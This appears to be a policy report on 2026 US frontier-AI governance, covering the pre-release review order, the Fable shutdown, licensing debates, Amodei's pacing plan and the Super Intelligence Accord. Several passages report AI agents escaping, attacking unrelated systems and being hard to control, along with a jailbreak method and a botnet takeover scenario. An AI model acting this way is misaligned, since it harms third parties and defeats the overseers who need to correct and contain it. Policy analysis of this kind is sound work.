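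Trump was applying the racers' premise that speed decides who wins. A 90-day wait before release would have taken up about 40 percent of the seven months by which Mythos was ahead of the trend, compared with 14 percent for a 30-day wait. But either wait would have slowed American progress at the frontier much less than these figures suggest, because a company can train its next model while it waits to release the current one. The delay would have had a larger effect on customers and on the company's revenue.

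Government records include another draft dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which contains a discussion of legal authority between the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and government lawyers. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the one he had dropped. BGR found two notable changes. The signed order shortened the 90 days to 30 and required consultation with the Commerce Department, which the May draft had left out.

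The second change was part of a dispute over who should review the most powerful models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a fight inside the White House over this and over how much the public would see. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had been testing the models, but officials told it to stop publishing its reviews while agencies implemented the order. Commerce ended up with a role in the process, with the decision going to the intelligence agencies.

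### The order of 2 June

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, number 14409. It told officials to design a process that would work roughly as follows:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
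2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows every step could wait well over a month to release it publicly.

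The tests cover only hacking, not whether a model could help design a virus or would resist human control. Biden had asked for tests of all these dangers in 2024. Trump's process is narrower, although it goes further in letting officials help choose a model's first users. It gives the government no power to refuse a release, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the whole order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

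Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. When dozens of organisations scan the same programs with similar models, they report the same flaws, and the software's maintainers have to sort through the duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. If Epoch AI is right that exploits are the larger danger, this may be the most useful part of the order, because it deals directly with the speed of repair.

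The White House announced the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the policy, explains that companies were willing to share information partly because a 2015 law shields them from liability for doing so. But that law was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official conceded that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged", and in August the Senate voted to extend it only until 11 December.

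### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was the version for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack (Brennan Center, 2026). Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks all of a model's forbidden abilities.

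At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Protect Democracy, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

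On its face, the directive did not restrict American users. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", so the department's power depended on the user's nationality. But Anthropic had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people, and no company could sort that many users by nationality in an hour and a half, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

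The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, and the department had not made it public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable. The company described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning to officials had apparently come from Amazon.

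Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, a recall is hard to justify. Epoch AI could not show that Mythos was far ahead at finding flaws in particular, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. A jailbreak that let users write exploits freely would have been much more serious. The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access.

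The RAND Europe exercises assumed that ministers would have no independent way to test a dangerous model. In June the US government had helped test Fable before its release, and three days after the launch it seems to have acted on another company's report. Better testing might have changed the decision, but only if the people who ordered the shutdown had trusted the results.

The department first let a group of trusted partners, whom it did not name, resume using Mythos 5, the stronger model, while the public model remained unavailable. Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

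In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that no one would need a licence to export either model or to let foreigners in the United States use it. He based this on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, after Anthropic had worked with the government. In export law, diversion means that goods end up with the wrong user. Lutnick's explanation therefore fits the law the department had used better than it fits the jailbreak, and it gave other developers no guidance on how strong their safeguards had to be.

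The same policy had meanwhile affected OpenAI, although the company received no order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general access as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. That was 12 days after the announcement, whereas the controls on Anthropic's models had lasted 18 days.

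### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, says that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, meaning one that exists in practice though not in law. He makes the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because officials now set the standards for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public may have them.

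Comparing the events of 2026 with the usual features of a licence gives a mixed result:

| Feature of a licence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to ask permission | None, and Trump disclaimed any in the order |
| An authority that decides | The NSA's director determines which models are covered, and officials clear the first users, but the order names nobody to approve a public release |
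| A known standard | The tests are classified and the detailed rules are secret |
| A penalty for going ahead without approval | None in the order, though the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model offline |
| Companies wait for approval | OpenAI did, for 12 days |
| Time limits and appeals | Up to 30 days for government access, with no limit on the trusted-partner stage and no right of appeal in the order |

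The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence for Conner's view. OpenAI wanted to launch, held back when officials asked, and launched broadly after they agreed. It might have accepted the request even if Fable had never gone offline, since it depends on the government for contracts and power permits and has many reasons to cooperate. But it had just seen a rival lose its two best models within an evening, so it was bound to feel pressure to comply with a request made two weeks later.

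Conner goes too far when he writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic had cooperated in testing Fable before the launch, and neither the company nor the government has said anything that suggests Anthropic refused a request to delay. The shutdown better supports the conclusion that cooperating does not protect a company. A licence at least protects its holder, because the authority has examined the product and allowed it on the market. Anthropic had no such protection, which is why Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

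People with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had proposed tighter government control of the most dangerous AI research, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) of an involuntary system of "licensing/preapproval". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that secret rules are contrary to the rule of law. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made up of interventions in particular companies.

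They disagree about the remedy. Thierer and Cato want less government control over AI. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been justified. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, with conditions such as disclosure and court review. Otherwise, he warns, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

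The best argument against calling this licensing is legal. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to enforce one. A company that refuses to take part in the voluntary process breaks no law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the disclaimer as a rejection of an "FDA for AI". It adds that Trump's official test of when a model becomes dangerous provides much of what a mandatory system would need.

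That legal protection helps only companies willing to use it, and the government has other laws it can turn to. Lawfare found at least a plausible basis for using export controls against Anthropic, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls them a strained fit. Someone who uses Fable receives its answers, not the model itself. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as an export, and an answer the model has not yet written is at most potentially accessible. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled goods, but the entry that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

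The term "de facto licensing" therefore fits the biggest American developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the company's own service. Officials have in practice decided when these developers may release a model and who may have it first. The term does not describe the whole market, because the rules exempt open-weight models. A developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, and nobody could then recall the model as Anthropic recalled Fable. Officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

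Neither the order nor the two interventions limited how fast companies could train new models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The risk to foreign sales is real, because customers abroad who saw Fable withdrawn overnight have a reason to prefer a model that Washington cannot shut off. The risk to the pace of research is smaller as long as developers can keep using a model that the public cannot use.

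### The secret framework

Trump had given officials 60 days to write the detailed rules. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they finished a seven-page document, dated 31 July, and went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also told the companies that the White House would not publish it. Semafor's industry sources saw this as an obvious problem, because a company has little reason to join a voluntary scheme if it doesn't know the rules. Outsiders also didn't know whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

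The public knows the framework's contents only from people who attended the briefings, and Protect Democracy's court filing collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs every use and restricts its own employees' access.

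The restriction on employees could slow work on the next model, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research long before the public sees them, and staff would lose that help for a month. It would also reduce the chance of an accident inside the company, such as the one in May when OpenAI's agents escaped. If the reports are right, this is the only part of the policy that restrains development as well as release.

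An unnamed White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the framework was unclassified but that nobody was therefore obliged to "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, and to which customers, without congressional oversight. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but that they disclosed very little. The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September.

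On 30 October the government refused that one too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* broke the news in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list of what officials had found and kept back, 60 pages in all:

- **The framework itself (seven pages).** Officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also relied on the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and on the confidentiality of advice inside the government.
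- **A draft of the executive order (seven pages).** This is the draft of 24 May, which officials withheld as confidential advice.
- **28 messages to AI companies (46 pages).** They name the partners whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. Officials said that the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the customer lists. A hacker who knew which organisations had early access to a powerful model would know which ones to steal from, and companies would share less with officials who published their clients' names. Keeping the tests secret is also reasonable, because they could show an adversary which attacks the NSA worries about. Trump's order provided for classifying the tests, but not the framework.

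The argument is much weaker for the framework. Developers, investors and state legislators have to plan around it, and the government could black out any sensitive passages and publish the rest. The national-security exemption applies only to classified records, yet in August a White House official had called the document unclassified. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified it later, after officials had gone through it with the companies.

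The withheld messages are also relevant to licensing. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing the users of new models the day before OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6, and more than a month before they finished the framework.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The only record officials identified was the draft of Trump's order. That draft may contain a careful legal analysis, but an executive order cannot give a president powers that Congress has not granted. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the draft secret.

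## The September 2026 decision not to slow down

The June order left companies free to train new models as fast as they could. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for limits on the speed of training as well, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed. President Trump refused within days. At the end of the month he and six companies signed a one-page promise that the companies would police themselves.

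### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to use AI this way very carefully, if at all. The second reason was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

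That puts the start of the danger between March and September 2027, which is unusually specific for such a warning. But the warning is about what AI could do by then, so a 2027 without incident would not prove him wrong.

His plan had three steps, which he thought governments and companies could take in any order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
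2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not want training to stop. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce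 the danger.

Amodei attached strict terms to any talks with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The title summarises the Chinese reply. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026).

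In terms of the race models, Amodei wants to preserve the American lead so that American companies can use some of it for safety. Under his terms, China would also have to slow down while remaining short of chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both sides. That threat is useful only if China can avoid being throttled by agreeing, but Amodei would keep the export controls even if China agreed. Amodei's terms may be good security policy, but they leave the United States with less to offer China.

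The two governments did make some progress that month. Around President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) later praised these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished they had a similar back channel.

### Who agreed and who objected

By the evening of 12 September, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), xAI (Elon Musk) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) had publicly said yes, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement.

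The leaders' statements suggest that the American companies are in what Abraham and colleagues call a trust game, in which each would hold back if the others did. But a company that meant to keep racing could have issued the same statement. On 29 September, Altman went a little further and said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Going public puts pressure on a company to grow quickly, so this was a real concession, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

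Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had dismissed such fears two days before Amodei's essay appeared, and he continued to call the risks overblown. Nvidia would lose business if its customers trained fewer models or if Washington stopped all sales of advanced chips to China.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports a more detailed case from David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company asks for rules that will hold back newer rivals. If Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he wrote, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so caution is in their own interest.

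The suspicion about motives is reasonable, and some supporters of regulation share it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, so he did not want an AI company to set the pace. Sacks concluded instead that there should be no new rules.

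The weaker part of Sacks's argument concerns permission. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and the danger that Amodei described could come from any of them. Liability does not solve this, because a company pays damages only after the harm, and only if someone can trace the harm to it. A swarm that took over the internet could do more damage than any company could pay for.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

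On a trip to Ireland, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. On 14 September, he called the fears "a hoax" in a phone call to Huang that an audience in Los Angeles heard live. On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and rejected global control of the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

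The slogan sums up the security argument for racing. It assumes there is something to win and that the winner will dominate the loser. Neither Trump nor his supporters have said much about how the winner would do this. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instinct was right. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked which abilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He also wondered why people treat the best model as decisive and give so little attention to factories, energy, engineers and alliances. Any of these could let the country with the weaker model stay competitive.

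Trump's claim to a large lead also makes haste harder to justify. If the United States is far ahead, it can spend some months on safety and still be ahead. He could reply that a country keeps its lead by not giving any of it away. That is true, but it would rule out a pause however large the lead became. In *AI 2027*, the fictional president decides against a pause when his advisers ask why they should stop while they are winning.

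Trump said the least about control, the premise that worried the company leaders. He told Huang that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world" but gave no reason. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". A president can force a model offline, as the Commerce Department had done in June. But he has to learn of the danger first, and the companies whose warnings Trump was dismissing know the most about their unreleased models.

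He had some reason for distrust, since companies may raise an alarm to get something from the government. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But people rarely ask for something that would ruin them unless they are worried, so his argument makes the warning more credible. Sacks assumed instead that regulation would make Anthropic richer at its rivals' expense. A halt to training might ruin a company, and costly paperwork might help it against its rivals, but the same rule could hardly do both.

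Amodei and Trump disagree about less than their dispute suggests. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building the most powerful AI first, and he wants tighter limits on chip sales than Huang would like. But he doubts that companies moving at their present speed can control what they build. Bauschard sees a tension in Amodei's position too. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

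### The new name and the Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had told the UN that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

The order changes no agency's powers, but it could make legislation more confusing. One loose proposal in Congress would ban superintelligent AI. A member who wants to ban systems far beyond human ability would now have to explain that the bill does not cover all "Super Intelligence," which includes the software that federal agencies use every day.

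Trump had lunch with technology executives the same day and afterwards published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Six people signed for the companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, although Nadella had supported a slowdown.

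The signatories agreed that every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches above all for hacking and for biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
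2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super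 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

The signatories left room for Congress to act, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though they would carry out the steps either way. Amodei called the pact only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

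Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own first one. The overlap is real but partial:

| | Amodei's plan of 12 September | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Object of scrutiny | Training methods, finished models, incidents and the company's promises | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended |
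| Limits on the pace of development | Companies agree on them with government support | None |
| Legal force | Governments should require embedded evaluators at every frontier company | None, though law may follow |

The words "as intended" matter in the Accord because each company decides what its own controls are for. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak safeguard works as its designers intended. Financial auditors avoid this problem by checking a company's accounts against standards the company did not write. The regular meetings might produce standards for AI, but the companies would be writing the standards they have to meet.

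The fourth layer addresses a real weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. The New York Times reported that day, in a story Basu summarises, that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns and its leaders had dismissed them, months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. Under the Accord, people who raise such warnings would also report to independent directors, who have less reason to protect a product launch. It is unclear whether the directors would overrule a chief executive, and they too would have a duty to shareholders who gain from speed.

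### The Super Intelligence Force

At the time of the Accord, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told it to keep the country the world leader in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans.

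The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on about 12 February 2027, a month before the earliest date in Amodei's warning. If he is right, the danger could begin soon after officials finish their recommendations, and any law would take longer.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first decisions. The group commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use research, and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is wider than that of the June order, under which the government tests models only for hacking, and it puts loss of control on the official agenda a month after Trump called the fear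 of it a hoax. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. According to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force's leaders told the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. No general federal law requires such reports, but after the events of June no company could assume the threat was empty.

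Incident reporting works best when people do not expect to be punished for the mistakes they report, which is why airlines and hospitals have learned to separate reporting from punishment. Anthropic would be reporting its most embarrassing incidents to the official whose memo had justified calling it a supply-chain risk. It may comply anyway, since a hidden incident would do more harm to it if discovered, but it would have reason to describe its problems as narrowly as it can. An independent body could instead collect the reports and pass on what the Pentagon needs.

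The group also has to settle a dispute inside the administration, and Clayton's task is to bring the two sides together. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models, which by October had covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. One of the Force's leaders is from the camp sceptical of oversight, and the Force reports to Wiles, who supports some.

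Kupor denied any "daylight" between the president and his officials on the aim: "We need to win." He thought the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies, but said it was too early to know. He promised that it would not produce a "Ph.D. dissertation". The group had not reported by early December.

### Anthropic slows down alone

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

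The speed limit resembles the red line in MAIM, and a company could evade it in the same way, by keeping a few researchers nominally in charge. A regulator with evaluators inside the company would at least see much more than a foreign intelligence agency. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews each proposal and notes that OpenAI says it also wants to pace.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law. It had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into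 making AI more capable.

Sacks had told Anthropic to do this in September, so it tests his view that a worried company can simply act. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. This is less than a hundredth of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

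A simple example, which is not the AI Futures Project's own model, shows how a wait by one company can postpone the first dangerous system by much less than the length of the wait. Suppose Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of being the first to build such a system, and that if it is first, its closest rival is one week behind. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, one week later than Anthropic would have. In the other 60 percent of cases, a rival would have been first anyway, so Anthropic's wait changes nothing. On average, the first dangerous system arrives 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 days later. If every company waited six weeks, it would arrive the full six weeks later.

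The delay still has some value. Anthropic may use the time to make its own model safer, which would help even if others build dangerous systems first. A company that has given up six weeks is also more believable when it asks others to do the same, and Amodei hopes rivals will copy the delay, as he says they have copied some of Anthropic's earlier safety practices. But if the aim is to give the whole field more time, two or three days is very little to gain from a six-week delay.

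Some employees think the problem is more serious than a six-week delay suggests. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

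These accounts are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter, but the accounts fit what the companies have said and done in public. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The most valuable internal use of a powerful model is to help build the next one, so a company that stopped releasing models but kept using them internally would still be speeding up the process that worried Amodei in September. The public would also know less about how far it had got.

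### Promises or law

Kupor's main argument for self-policing is that AI changes too quickly for legislation. He said the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it. This is a good objection to a law that fixes technical limits, such as an amount of computing power above which a developer needs permission, but a much weaker one to turning the Accord into law, because the four layers contain no such limits. A duty to have working controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee would not go out of date with the next model. Congress imposed broadly similar duties on companies' financial reporting in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

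Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law, and that these can rival government oversight. The mechanism is plausible, because once an auditor has told the directors about a fault, a company that sells shares to the public cannot safely assure investors that all is well, and the directors cannot later say that they did not know. But securities law protects investors from deception and does not prohibit a company from taking a risk it has honestly disclosed. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning protects the company in court but does not reduce the risk.

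Karpf's objection applies to both the Accord and Amodei's evaluators. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. As Karpf wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at an AI company can report it, but the company decides what to do next. Amodei would probably agree, since he wants governments to require the evaluators.

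Binding rules have their own difficulties. Congress was divided and had passed no comprehensive AI law. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology, and that a regulator that depends on the companies' expertise may end up approving whatever they propose. The government had also used its powers over AI erratically that year, so the companies had reason to fear giving it wide discretion. An American law also would not bind China, although neither would an American promise.

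Unlike the Accord, a law can apply to every domestic developer at once. This matters more for the pace of development than for audits, which any company can arrange for itself at modest cost. As long as a company that slows down loses its position and gives the world only a few extra days, even one that believes in slowing down has little reason to do much of it. The company leaders who supported Amodei in September were in effect asking the government to remove this disincentive, which the Accord left in place.

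In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. That majority would not necessarily support any particular law, and people may answer differently once they hear the drawbacks of a slowdown. The poll bears more directly on the government's decision, nine days after polling closed, to let AI companies police themselves, because 73 percent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

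## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins assumes that China is in the same race. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and by public measures in 2026 their best models were roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state wants superintelligence or is organising the country to build it first.

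### What the state has said and paid for

In 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, planned to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well short of AGI. In its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party also called for AI throughout the economy, and for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

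The leadership came closest to endorsing AGI in April 2023, when the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. The next month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the model behind a chatbot, and officials were reacting to ChatGPT, so they may have meant only that China needed its own language models. When Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about AI two years later, he stressed applications and self-reliance.

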